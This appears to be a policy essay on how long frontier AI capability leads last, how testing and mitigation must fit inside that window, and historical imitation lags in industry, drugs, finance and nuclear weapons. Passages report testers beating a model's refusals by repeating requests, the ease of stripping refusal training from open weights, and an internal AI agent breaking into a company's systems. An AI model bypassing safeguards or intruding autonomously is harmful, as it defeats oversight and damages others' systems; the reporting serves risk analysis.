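# How Long Frontier AI Capability Leads Last, and Whether That Leaves Time to Test and Prepare

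## What is a capability lead, and how does it set the time for testing?

A capability lead is how long one AI developer's models can do something that the models of a named set of followers cannot. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which was then among the best models at short hacking tasks and was available to outsiders only through a service Anthropic controlled. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and it did about as well on the same tasks.

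The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from work a data analyst might manage to work that needs an expert. AISI describes the months between two such releases as preparation time, when defenders with access to the stronger model can act before the same skill becomes available without safeguards. The question is whether a few months is enough to test a dangerous capability, release it carefully and put defences in place.

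Opus 4.6 was a *frontier model* when it came out, meaning a model at or near the highest capability any developer had reached at that date. In April 2026, two newer models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. By June, GLM-5.2 had caught up with Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 was no longer at the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best downloadable model at hacking when it came out, but was still significantly weaker than the strongest American models.

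How reassuring that is depends on the worry. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Watching the frontier is useful for judging how fast the field is moving. But what matters to someone who fears a particular level of skill, say enough to help a novice hack a power grid, is the date when that level becomes widely available, which the leader's further progress does not postpone. A developer could stay four months ahead forever and still see each dangerous skill spread four months after it appeared. Toner accepts the counterargument that defenders can always use the newest model against attackers who have only an older one, but only to some extent and in some cases, and many of the defences she has in mind, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, don't rely on AI.

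Months are not the only way to express a lead. In any industry, the *imitation lag* is the time between an innovation's first appearance and the first rival equivalent. The AI counterpart is the *matching lag*, the time between the first model to reach a given score and the first follower to reach it. It means little until someone says which score. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks, but in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. (AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence, since it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going.)

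A *score gap* is the difference in capability score between leader and follower on the same date. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). In May 2026, it reported that the best downloadable models trailed the frontier by four months on average, or 8 points. One figure can't simply be converted into the other, because Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points is about seven months of progress. The mismatch is probably partly because the frontier moves in jumps. A matching lag is counted from the day the leader first reached the follower's level, while a score gap includes the gains from everything the leader has released since.

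*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long agreements to restrain AI can hold, also treats the capability gap and the time to catch up as separate quantities. A lead provides time until a follower closes the gap. In the study's model, a follower closes it faster if it depends little on knowledge spreading from the leader.

Testing and defence both have to fit into this time. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or can act dangerously on its own. Ordinary benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a dangerous-capability evaluation should meet a harder standard and show how the model changes a credible route to harm, given what the attacker could already do without it.

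A *mitigation* is any measure that lowers the harm a capability can do. Some mitigations apply to the model, such as filters on requests or monitoring of users. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how developers set thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk, and commit to tighter security and limits on use once a model crosses them. Other mitigations change the world around the model, such as software patches or the screening of DNA orders. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for doing both, since controls on the model become less feasible as models get cheaper to build. *Staged release* gives access to wider groups over time, often defenders first, so that some mitigation can begin before everyone has the model.

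### Three kinds of follower

A *closed model* is one that people can reach only through its developer's own service. The developer can monitor use, ban users, repair a safeguard that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model altogether. When a rival laboratory matches the leader with another closed model, the leader can no longer decide alone how cautiously to proceed, and both companies' safeguards have to work. Safeguards can still limit how people use the capability, if the rival builds them. But Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of release decisions, notes that users can probe and bypass safeguards, and that a state agency or organised criminal group may be able to steal the model itself.

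An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that determine what it does) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can't monitor use, apply filters or ban users on downloaded copies, because it no longer controls access. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after it is downloaded, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

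The developer also cannot take the release back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But people who already have the weights can keep running and redistributing them, and the developer cannot make anyone install a later fix.

The *evaluation window* is the time between a developer first having a capability it can test and others having that capability without safeguards. The release of an open-weight model with the capability usually ends this window. Testers can keep studying the capability afterward, but nobody can use their results to decide who gets it. The window may close before the open-weight model matches the closed model's scores. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by the most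 that a well-resourced user could extract from it with further training, and a closed model by the system as its provider runs it. On that view, an open-weight model can cross a danger threshold at a lower score than a closed one.

There are exceptions, such as when a developer tries to remove a skill before releasing a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did this by cutting hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It is doubtful that this gave much protection. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model performed about as well in three new simulated networks as a closed model Anthropic had released in June.

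Model size is another obstacle. For an earlier model, Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. Commey points out that for anyone without such equipment, being able to download a model is still far from being able to use it.

That obstacle disappears once a model of the same ability fits on consumer hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. A well-funded attacker doesn't need to wait for models to run on consumer hardware. That change brings in the opportunists in Commey's model, whose numbers grow as access gets cheaper. By then the evaluation window has usually closed, but more people can use the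 capability.

### Window and slack

The accounting takes two lines:

**Window** = time the leader holds the capability privately before release + matching lag measured from release

**Slack** = window − time for tests and mitigations that cannot run in parallel

The window depends on how soon the first follower has the capability without safeguards. If two jobs can be done at the same time, only the longer one counts toward the time subtracted.

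In this example, which uses invented numbers, a laboratory finishes a model that can find and exploit flaws in common software. It tests the model for one month, spends two months building filters against misuse, and releases it at the end of month three. Trusted defenders get access when testing ends. They need two months to find the flaws and four more to write patches and get people to install them. Testing, finding the flaws and patching them have to happen in sequence, so together they take 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 months. The filters add no time because engineers build them while the defenders search.

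In a hypothetical case, defenders need four months after a model's release to put patches in place, and another developer matches the model after three. If that developer is a rival laboratory with working safeguards, and no open-weight model matches the original until seven months after release, the defenders finish three months before the open-weight model arrives. If the model that arrives at three months is itself open-weight, attackers get the capability a month before the patches are in place.

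| Invented figures, in months | First match is a rival laboratory | First match is an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Private holding time | 3 | 3 |
| Release to first follower without safeguards | 7 | 3 |
| Window | 10 | 6 |
| Work that must happen in sequence | 7 | 7 |
| Slack | +3 | −1 |

The two cases differ only in the kind of follower. In both, the leader did the same things and the follower caught up on the same date.

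In the first formula, an extra month of secrecy may add less than a month to the window, because followers keep working in the meantime. If they are making progress on their own, the delay may simply shorten the lag after release by a month. Delay helps more when followers depend on the release, for instance because they rely on *distillation*, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and is hard to do without access to the leader's model.

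Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for a similar interval, but hers starts when people can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any developer has it. Better forecasts would then also give defenders more time by starting the buffer earlier, which delaying a release cannot do.

Slack also treats every duration as known, and in practice none of them is. Commey handles this with probabilities. A developer gives selected defenders a model first and releases it publicly after a time τ. The head start is useful only if the defenders deploy their protection before the public release and also before an adversary gets an adequate substitute by some other route:

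T(protection) < min{T(adversary), τ}

Commey assumes that both times are random and exponentially distributed, which means that the chance of the event in the next week is always the same, however long everyone has waited. If protection arrives at rate μ and the adversary's substitute at rate λ, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, the adversary gains the capability at a rate of 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of a little over a year. If protection takes six months on average (μ = 2, inside the range Commey explores) and the developer holds the model back for six months (τ), protection comes in time about 52% of the time. Holding the model back forever raises this only to about 68%, because the adversary may still steal the model, build its own or obtain a foreign one. Commey offers such inputs as illustrations, and no one has measured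 the real rates. Still, the example shows why planning with no slack is risky. When protection takes as long on average as the developer holds the model back, it is nearly as likely to be late as on time.

### What release dates leave out

AISI's comparison measures lags between public releases, because outsiders can see those dates. But a leader may have a capability long before releasing it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver was IM1, a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The model's capability was already affecting other companies' computers, but there was no release date from which to measure a lag.

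Followers also hold models back. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and let only selected security partners use the model during that time. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users of its own service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. So a single follower can have different arrival dates for partner access, access through its own service, and published weights.

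The correction is easy to write down, though hard to fill in:

Capability lead = lag between releases + leader's private time − follower's private time

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an open-weight model comes out four months after the leader's release. The leader had its model for three months before releasing it, and the follower had its own for one. The lead was 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months, and the evaluation window was 4 + 3 = 7 months. The published figure of four months understates both. If the follower had instead held its model for five months before release, the lead would have been only two months, and the same published figure would have overstated it.

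The window stays at seven months in either case if the danger comes from outsiders who need the published weights. If the leader is worried about the follower itself, or about a government that can use the follower's unreleased model, the follower's private testing gives no protection, and the time to prepare ends when that model first works.

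## How quickly do firms in other industries copy an innovation?

Decades before the first large AI models, economists were measuring how long firms keep an innovation to themselves. Their estimates range from less than a year to more than ten years, mostly because they timed different events.

Suppose a chemical company invents a new plastic. *Leakage* happens when rivals learn what the company is working on or how the plastic works. *Imitation* happens when a rival brings out an equivalent, which ends the imitation lag. *Adoption*, which is slower, happens as manufacturers switch to the new material, whoever sells it. A rival might learn how to make the plastic within months, need two more years to build a plant, and then wait a decade for the last big customer to switch.

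A leakage figure is too short to use as an imitation lag, and an adoption figure is far too long.

### When rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. They may have learned how products worked slightly sooner. According to *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987), the median respondent in all but one of the ten industries put the wait at six to twelve months.

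The time rivals take to learn of a firm's decision to develop a product is measured from when the firm commits to the project, while the time they take to learn how the product works is measured from when there is something to copy. So if a product takes three years to develop, rivals will usually know it is coming 18 to 24 months before it goes on sale.

A firm answering this kind of question has to guess what its rivals knew and when. If it missed some leaks, the true times are shorter than the ones it reported. But a rival that knows how a product works may still be far from being able to make it.

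Some of this knowledge spreads through conversation. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes engineers who need specialised, unpublished know-how. Working it out in-house can be slow and expensive, so they have good reason to ask other specialists, and those most likely to know often work for a competitor.

Research managers didn't rate such conversations very highly, though. Levin and colleagues asked them to score ways of learning about a rival's technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Conversations with the rival's employees averaged 3.6, the lowest score. Doing their own research scored highest, at 4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products, and taking a rival's product apart also scored 4.8. In a group of 43 industries, however, the best way to learn about a new process was to hire the rival's researchers.

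The best way to learn what a competitor has done is to do the research again. One manager who helped test the questions explained that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's own projects. If that's typical, firms with strong research of their own will catch up faster, even when all firms hear the same rumours.

Citations can trace the spread of knowledge without relying on anyone's memory. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) used about 230,000 scientific papers published between 1981 and 1999 by the 200 American firms that did the most research. Citations from one firm to another's papers peaked 3.3 years after publication, compared with 4.8 years for the same firms' patents.

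These are the most common lags, and the averages are a good deal longer. Adams and colleagues fitted a curve in which the chance that one paper cites another after L years is proportional to

e^(−aL) × (1 − e^(−bL))

The first part falls at rate a as the older work goes out of date, and the second rises at rate b as more people learn about it. When b is small compared with a, as it was in these data, the curve peaks at about 1/a years and the average lag is about twice that. The average lag is therefore more than six years for papers and more than nine for patents.

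These citation lags include the time it takes to read the earlier paper, do new work, write it up and get it through review, so they don't show that the firms behind Mansfield's one-year figure were wrong about how fast information leaks. Firms' citations of their own papers peaked at 1.8 years, even though nothing had to leak. The extra 1.5 years for outsiders is a closer measure of leakage, but it includes the wait for the earlier paper to come out, which its authors' colleagues can skip.

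Patent citations are even harder to interpret, because examiners and attorneys often choose them, and the inventor may never have seen the earlier patent. Papers and patents also leave out what firms keep secret.

The lag varies widely between fields. In a 2004 draft of the same study, Adams and colleagues found that citations between universities peaked after 1.75 years in physics and 4.25 years in computer science, the slowest field. The computer science figure is surprising, since computer scientists pick up each other's ideas quickly. It is probably high partly because the data covered only journals, and computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. The estimates also changed somewhat between versions (the lag between firms was about 3.5 years in the draft), so they are only approximate.

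### When a rival has its own version

Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first systematic attempt to measure imitation itself in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). They studied 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, choosing the firms and products more or less at random from major firms in the American Northeast. According to Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as the original on average and took about 70% as long.

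Products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, and not because the copies were better. Often the innovator had built up know-how from long experience with similar products, which rivals couldn't get from a patent or a sample.

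Rivals had copied 34 of the 48 products. For the other 14, the researchers used detailed estimates from the innovating firm, so the results depend partly on firms' opinions of how hard their own products would be to copy. Leaving those 14 out, however, would have biased the sample toward products that are easy to copy.

The 70% figure is easy to misuse. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, defines imitation time as running from the start of the imitator's own applied research to the day its version goes on sale. It measures how long the job takes, and doesn't depend on when the innovator launched. To get an imitation lag from it, one also needs to know when the imitator began:

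Imitation lag = imitator's start date, counted from the launch + 0.7 × innovator's development time

Suppose the original took 36 months to develop and the copy therefore takes about 25. If the imitator begins on launch day, the lag is 25 months. If it waits a year to see whether the product sells, the lag is 37 months. If it hears about the project early and begins a year before the launch, the lag can fall to 13 months.

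An imitator could do even better if it hears about the project 15 months in, in line with the 1985 figures, and begins at once. It would then start 21 months before the launch and finish only four months after it. This is probably too generous, because a rival that knows only that a project exists can't learn much from the finished product, and may need more than 70% of the time the innovator took. Still, a short lag doesn't have to mean that copying is easy, since the imitator may just have started early.

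Mansfield also reports that, within four years of launch, rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products in the sample. If the chance of imitation was the same in every month, half of them would have had an imitator after about three years. This rough conversion gives a lag of years rather than months for products that had legal protection.

This figure covers only successful innovations. The share with an imitator after four years was presumably lower for innovations in general, because few firms copy products that fail. But successful products are the right comparison for estimating how long a valuable capability stays with one firm.

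The time saved by copying also depends on who is copying. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, compared 30 pairs of American and Japanese firms of similar size. Each firm reported how long it had taken to develop new products based on outside technology, many of which imitated other products in important respects, and new products based on its own technology. The Japanese firms took about 25% less time when they used outside technology, while the American firms saved almost no time.

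American firms finished the development work faster when they could build on someone else's technology. They then lost the advantage, because moving the product from the laboratory to the market took at least as long as it did for a product of their own. Mansfield attributes this partly to how much they spent on marketing, whereas Japanese firms put more into adapting the product and making it cheaply. Outside technology is a broader category than imitation, so this is an imperfect check on the 70% figure, but it suggests that copying saves time mainly on research and that imitators gain less when most of the work comes later.

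### How long managers expected copying to take

Levin and colleagues covered many more industries in their survey, often called the Yale survey, of 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. Each manager estimated how long it would typically take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant impact on the market. They gave separate estimates for major and typical innovations, with and without a patent.

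The table counts industries by the median answer of their managers, for new products.

| Type of new product | A year or less | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years, or no timely copy possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 57 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 15 |
| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 13 |
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 |

In most industries, firms expected copying a major unpatented product to take one to three years. In two thirds of industries, they expected a typical unpatented product to be copied within a year. They expected new processes to take slightly longer to copy in most cases, but the pattern was similar.

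The estimated time for a rival to duplicate a major unpatented product was under six months in only 3 of the 129 industries in the table. Epoch AI found that downloadable AI models trailed the frontier by four months, which is very short by that standard. The two figures measure slightly different things, since reaching a score on a set of benchmarks is easier than having a noticeable effect on a market, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

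The survey figures also describe a typical rival, but the imitation lag ends when the fastest rival copies the innovation. If three rivals would need 12, 24 and 36 months, a manager might reasonably answer 24, even though the first would catch up after 12. This matters because there was usually more than one capable rival. In the median industry, managers thought that three to five firms could duplicate a major new product, and six to ten could duplicate a typical one.

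These answers are more trustworthy than ratings from 1 to 7 because managers chose from ranges of months and years, which mean the same thing from one person to the next. The economist Zvi Griliches, commenting on the survey when it came out, doubted that one manager's 5 was the same as another's. He found that the ratings for secrecy or good customer service revealed little about how industries differed. Levin replied that the answers on duplication time did better, and they did vary between industries by more than chance would explain.

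But managers were still generalising from memory, and 55 of the 130 industries had only one or two respondents. Memory and perspective can change an estimate quite a bit. When Mansfield asked firms in Japan and the United States how much longer Americans took to develop new products, Japanese firms said 18% and American firms said 6%.

Another commentator, Richard Gilbert, pointed out that the sample was missing firms that had tried to compete and failed. Such a survey will tend to miss failed attempts at copying, so it may make imitation look more dependable than it was. Levin and colleagues also left out firms without publicly traded shares, which excluded most small start-ups. It's hard to say which way this biases the result, because start-ups might have copied faster than large firms, or they might have lacked the factories and sales staff to use what they knew.

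### What slowed imitators down

In most cases, patents did little to keep imitators away. Mansfield reports that, according to the firms in the 1981 study, patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%. The figure was only about 7% in electronics and machinery, but about 30% for prescription drugs. Without a patent, it would often have been cheap and quick to work out a new drug's composition and start making it.

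The effect on timing was just as uneven. The firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%.

Patents occasionally help imitators, because a firm must publish how its invention works to get one. For two unpatented products in the 1981 study, a patent would have made copying cheaper and quicker by disclosing what the firm had kept secret. In the Yale survey, managers in a few industries also said that patents reduced the time or cost of copying certain kinds of innovation.

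Complexity could protect a product from copying better than patents did. Levin and colleagues found several industries, including guided missiles, where patents were fairly weak but copying was still very expensive. They suggest that these products are hard to take apart and understand.

The Yale survey asked how firms protected the advantage from a new product. Patents to prevent copying scored 4.3 out of 7, lead time scored 5.4, and good sales or service scored 5.6. Lead time means being first, along with the customers, experience and reputation a firm can gain before competitors arrive. Managers' ratings of lead time were almost unrelated to their estimates of how long duplication took. Levin and colleagues find this reasonable, since a firm can profit from being first even if copying is fairly quick. These are managers' opinions, and market histories would be needed to measure how long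 first movers actually had a market to themselves.

The commercial value of a lead is therefore a poor guide to its value for safety. A firm can profit from a lead of a few months by signing up customers who then stay. But if testing a capability and repairing the software it threatens takes seven months, being first does not shorten that work.

The Yale survey dates from 1983, and some of the conditions it describes had changed a decade later. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports on a 1994 Carnegie Mellon University survey answered by 1,478 industrial laboratories. The laboratories gave the share of their recent innovations that each method had protected effectively, rather than rating the methods. For new products, secrecy and lead time each came out at just over 50%, and patents came last.

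The rise of secrecy was the main surprise. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that appeared in both surveys, using only the large firms in their own sample to match the earlier one. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none of these industries in the Yale survey, but in 24 of them by 1994. Large firms also rated patents more highly than before, after changes to American law in the 1980s strengthened them.

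Cohen and colleagues don't know why secrecy became so much more important, but it may be partly because patents reveal too much. They asked laboratories about the latest invention they had decided not to patent. The most common reason for that decision was that rivals could legally invent around a patent, and many laboratories also objected to disclosing so much information.

These results don't directly measure how long imitation took in 1994. If secrecy was working, leaks may have slowed since Mansfield's 1985 study. But other changes pointed toward faster copying. Mansfield notes that American companies were passing technology to their foreign subsidiaries much sooner. About 75% of the technologies transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries between 1969 and 1978 were less than five years old, compared with about 27% in the 1960s. It isn't clear which effect was stronger, and neither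 survey covers the period after firms began sharing research and hiring over the internet. The numbers from the 1980s are therefore weak estimates of how fast firms copy today, but they are better evidence that copying a major innovation used to take years, even though rivals generally knew how it worked within about a year.

### When a whole industry has it

Adoption is slower still. In work published from 1961 onward, Mansfield tracked how important new techniques, such as continuous mining machines and a new type of coke oven, spread through the American coal, steel, railway and brewing industries. It generally took more than ten years after a technique's first commercial use for all the major firms in an industry to start using it.

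Industrial robots spread at a similar pace. Mansfield's 1988 study found that it took about 12 years, on average, from the first use of robots in an American industry until half of the major firms that could use them did. In Japan it took about eight years. Numerically controlled machine tools, which came before robots, reached the same point in the United States in only about five years.

These delays depended more on whether a new technique would pay, how much money it required and how large the firm was than on ignorance, since a factory could buy a robot without having to discover how robots worked. Japanese companies often bought robots that promised a return of 20% a year, while American companies frequently insisted on 30% or more. This difference helps explain why Japanese firms had so many more robots once they began using them. Mansfield found that robots also spread faster from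 firm to firm in Japan because Japanese industries started later and could learn from what others had already tried.

A ten-year adoption curve is much less reassuring when the capability is dangerous, because the first few attackers to use it may be enough to do serious harm. For defenders, slow adopters matter as much as quick ones, because a software patch protects only the organisations that install it.

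## How long have first movers stayed alone in markets and in weapons?

The Yale survey asked managers how long copying would take. Records of product launches, drug approvals and weapons tests show when a second version arrived, without relying on anyone's memory or guesses. But researchers often leave out products that no rival ever matched, because there is no second date to record. This makes the typical lead look shorter than it was.

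### New products since 1887

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long it took competitors to begin entering the market after the commercial introduction of 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

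DiMasi and Paquette (2004) summarise Agarwal and Gort's explanation for this result in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*. Skilled workers moved between employers more readily, and scientific and technical information spread faster. Foreign firms added to the number of possible competitors, and growing markets gave them all more to gain by entering. The opposite result was also possible, since large factories, heavy advertising and control of scarce materials can all keep newcomers out.

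Some early products may have had no competitor for decades because too few people wanted them, so the 33-year average doesn't mean that copying a product in 1900 took a generation. With only 46 products spread over a century, one or two slow cases can also raise an average a lot.

The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a review of research on pioneering firms, also concludes that competitors seem to respond faster than they once did. The 3.4 years for the latest period is close to the roughly three years that Mansfield's figures imply for successful patented products.

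### New drugs

A *first-in-class* drug is the first on the market to work in a particular way. DiMasi and Paquette of Tufts University found 72 classes of drug whose first member was approved in the United States between 1960 and 1998 and had at least one rival by the end of 2003. They counted drugs as rivals if doctors used them mainly for the same conditions and the drugs either had a similar chemical structure or acted on the body in the same way.

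The medians and counts below come from the approval dates they list. The last column shows how many of the later drugs in each group of classes had entered human trials somewhere in the world before the first drug was approved.

| First drug approved | Classes | Median years to second drug | Classes with a gap over three years | Later drugs already in human trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 9 | 7.2 | 6 | 17% |
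| 1970s | 11 | 10.5 | 10 | 27% |
| 1980–84 | 5 | 7.2 | 4 | 50% |
| 1985–89 | 14 | 4.1 | 11 | 67% |
| 1990–94 | 15 | 3.0 | 7 | 92% |
| 1995–98 | 18 | 1.2 | 3 | 96% |

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked how often one organisation leads its nearest competitor by three years or more. For new kinds of drug, leads that long were normal in the 1970s and unusual by the late 1990s. In a third of the latest drug classes, regulators approved the second drug within three months of the first.

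Part of this fall could be an illusion, because the data leave out classes without a follower, and newer classes had less time to get one. A class from the 1970s had decades, while one from 1998 had only five years. To check for this, DiMasi and Paquette looked for drugs from 1995 to 1998 that still had no rival on the market but had one in clinical trials, and found five. If all five rivals had won approval, the median for those years would have risen from 1.2 years to only about 1.7.

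Copying can't explain gaps this short. Developing a drug takes an average of 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval. If a copy took 70% as long as the original, which was Mansfield's average across several industries, it would take at least seven years. A company whose version arrived 1.2 years after the first must then have started almost six years before the first drug's approval. For example, the painkiller Celebrex won approval on the last day of 1998, and Vioxx, from the same class, followed in May 1999, too soon for its development to have begun after Celebrex was approved.

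DiMasi and Paquette describe drug development as a race in which the winner is called the breakthrough and the others look like imitators. By the late 1990s, two thirds of the later drugs had started the last and largest stage of human trials before the first drug won approval. In a substantial number of cases, the first drug approved had not been the first to start human trials.

A drug that was already in trials when the first one launched may still have begun as an imitation, because companies publish patents and present early results years before a launch. Patent dates help test this because they show when a company had its own version of the idea. DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, examined patent filings as well as development histories and again concluded that a race was a better description than imitation.

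The drug industry's trade association gave a grant for that study, and the study's conclusion suits companies accused of wasting money on copies. Still, approval dates are public, and the short gaps between them don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

Later figures from Tufts show the same pattern, though not a steady trend. According to RAPS, an association for specialists in drug regulation, a study of 40 classes whose first drug arrived between 1998 and 2011 found that 42% of later drugs were in the last stage of trials when the first arrived. For the classes from 2005 to 2011, the figure was 57%. Both are below the two thirds that DiMasi and Paquette reported for the late 1990s, perhaps partly because the samples are small. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Drug Companies in Competitive Development Races to be First to Market* reports that half of the competing drugs in the 1998–2011 classes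 launched within 2.7 years of the first. This includes third and fourth entrants, so the second drug typically came sooner.

DiMasi and Paquette think one reason companies began working on the same drugs at the same time is that they stopped screening chemicals more or less at random and started designing drugs around published biology. Companies that read the same science tend to have the same ideas. From the late 1980s, companies were also under commercial pressure to get new drugs out earlier, because a 1984 law had made it easier to sell cheap generic copies once patents expired.

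### New securities

Copying can be fast when a product's design is public. Investment banks invent new *securities*, such as unusual kinds of bond, which companies can sell to raise money, and the banks earn a fee for each sale they arrange. The economist Peter Tufano studied 58 of these inventions in 1989. His sample covered 1,944 public offerings between 1974 and 1986, according to Frame and White's *Empirical Studies of Financial Innovation*.

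Lopez and Roberts (1997), in *First Mover Advantages in Financial Service Innovations*, report that rivals entered within a year in 60% of cases. On average, the inventor completed fewer than two deals before rivals entered. Imitating a security cost 50% to 75% less than inventing it.

Banks that invented new securities had little protection from imitators. Bhattacharyya and Nanda explain in *Client Discretion, Switching Costs, and Financial Innovation* that inventors generally couldn't patent a security, and that its details became public as soon as the bank filed the offering with the American regulator. Rivals could copy the design from the filing without taking the product apart or hiring the inventor's staff.

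*Advantageous Innovation and Imitation in the Underwriting Market of Corporate Securities* (Herrera and Schroth) gives a more exact lag from a later sample of 50 new securities that American companies issued between 1985 and 2004. Rivals imitated 18 of them, after a median of 215 days, about seven months. The mean was 484 days because a few took years. Schroth's earlier study of similar data, *Innovation, Differentiation and the Choice of an Underwriter* (2006), found that a rival had arranged the second deal for 10 of the 18.

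The seven-month median covers only the securities that somebody copied. Nobody copied the other 32, in many cases probably because few companies wanted them. Half of the 50 securities had five or fewer deals in total.

The inventors nevertheless kept a large share of the business. In Tufano's data, banks averaged 48% of the market for securities they had invented and 15% for those they had imitated. Herrera and Schroth think this is because the inventors had skills that rivals couldn't learn from the public documents. One of their examples is a preferred share that turns into an ordinary share after three years, with a cap on how much the investor can gain. A rival could copy the cap at once, but needed experience to know where to set it for a particular company.

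They tested this idea with the banks' fees. For the first security of a new type, the inventor could initially charge 10% to 15% more than its imitators, who needed 9 to 12 deals to compete on equal terms. For the tenth security in a line of similar ones, imitators needed fewer than two deals, since by then everyone had practice with the type. So the first copy can appear well before copies are as good as the original, even when the product's design is completely open.

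### The atomic bomb

Governments have more reason than banks to keep a design secret, and more money to spend on catching up. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks later.

Espionage played a large part in the first Soviet bomb. Soviet spies reported early on that a bomb could be made from plutonium, which a reactor can produce from ordinary uranium. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design closely. Soviet physicists had their own design, which was lighter and about twice as powerful, but they didn't test it until 1951 because their leaders wanted the first test to use a design they knew would work.

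Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its first atomic bomb. Spying probably didn't save more because the hardest part was making plutonium. That took uranium, reactors and chemical plants, which spies could describe but not supply. Much of the uranium in the first Soviet reactor came from stocks Soviet teams had taken from Germany at the end of the war.

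The dates of the reactors fit this explanation. The first American reactor began running in December 1942 and the first Soviet one in December 1946, so the Soviet Union was already four years behind at that stage. Each country then needed about 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test. The Soviet Union had a stolen design and still took as long as the Americans, who had to invent theirs. (It was also recovering from a devastating war, so without the design it might well have taken longer.)

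The Soviet project was partly a copy and partly a race. It began in 1943 with a small team, and Stalin gave it the highest priority only in August 1945, after Hiroshima had shown that the bomb worked. That same month, the US government published an official history, the Smyth Report, which explained in general terms how the Americans had made their bomb material. Counting from August 1945, the Soviet effort took four years. The American effort had taken about three from the time the army took charge in 1942, so by Mansfield's measure the copy took longer than the original.

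British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb first-hand, but Britain lacked the industry to make the material for one. The United States ended most of the cooperation in 1946, so Britain had to build its own reactors and plants. It tested its first bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after the Americans and three after the Soviet Union.

The Americans expected a longer lead than they got. In the summer of 1949, weeks before the first Soviet atomic test, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it. The next lead, in hydrogen bomb designs that could be scaled up to almost any size, was shorter. It lasted from the American test in November 1952 to the Soviet test in November 1955. By then both countries had reactors, trained weapons scientists and active research on the problem.

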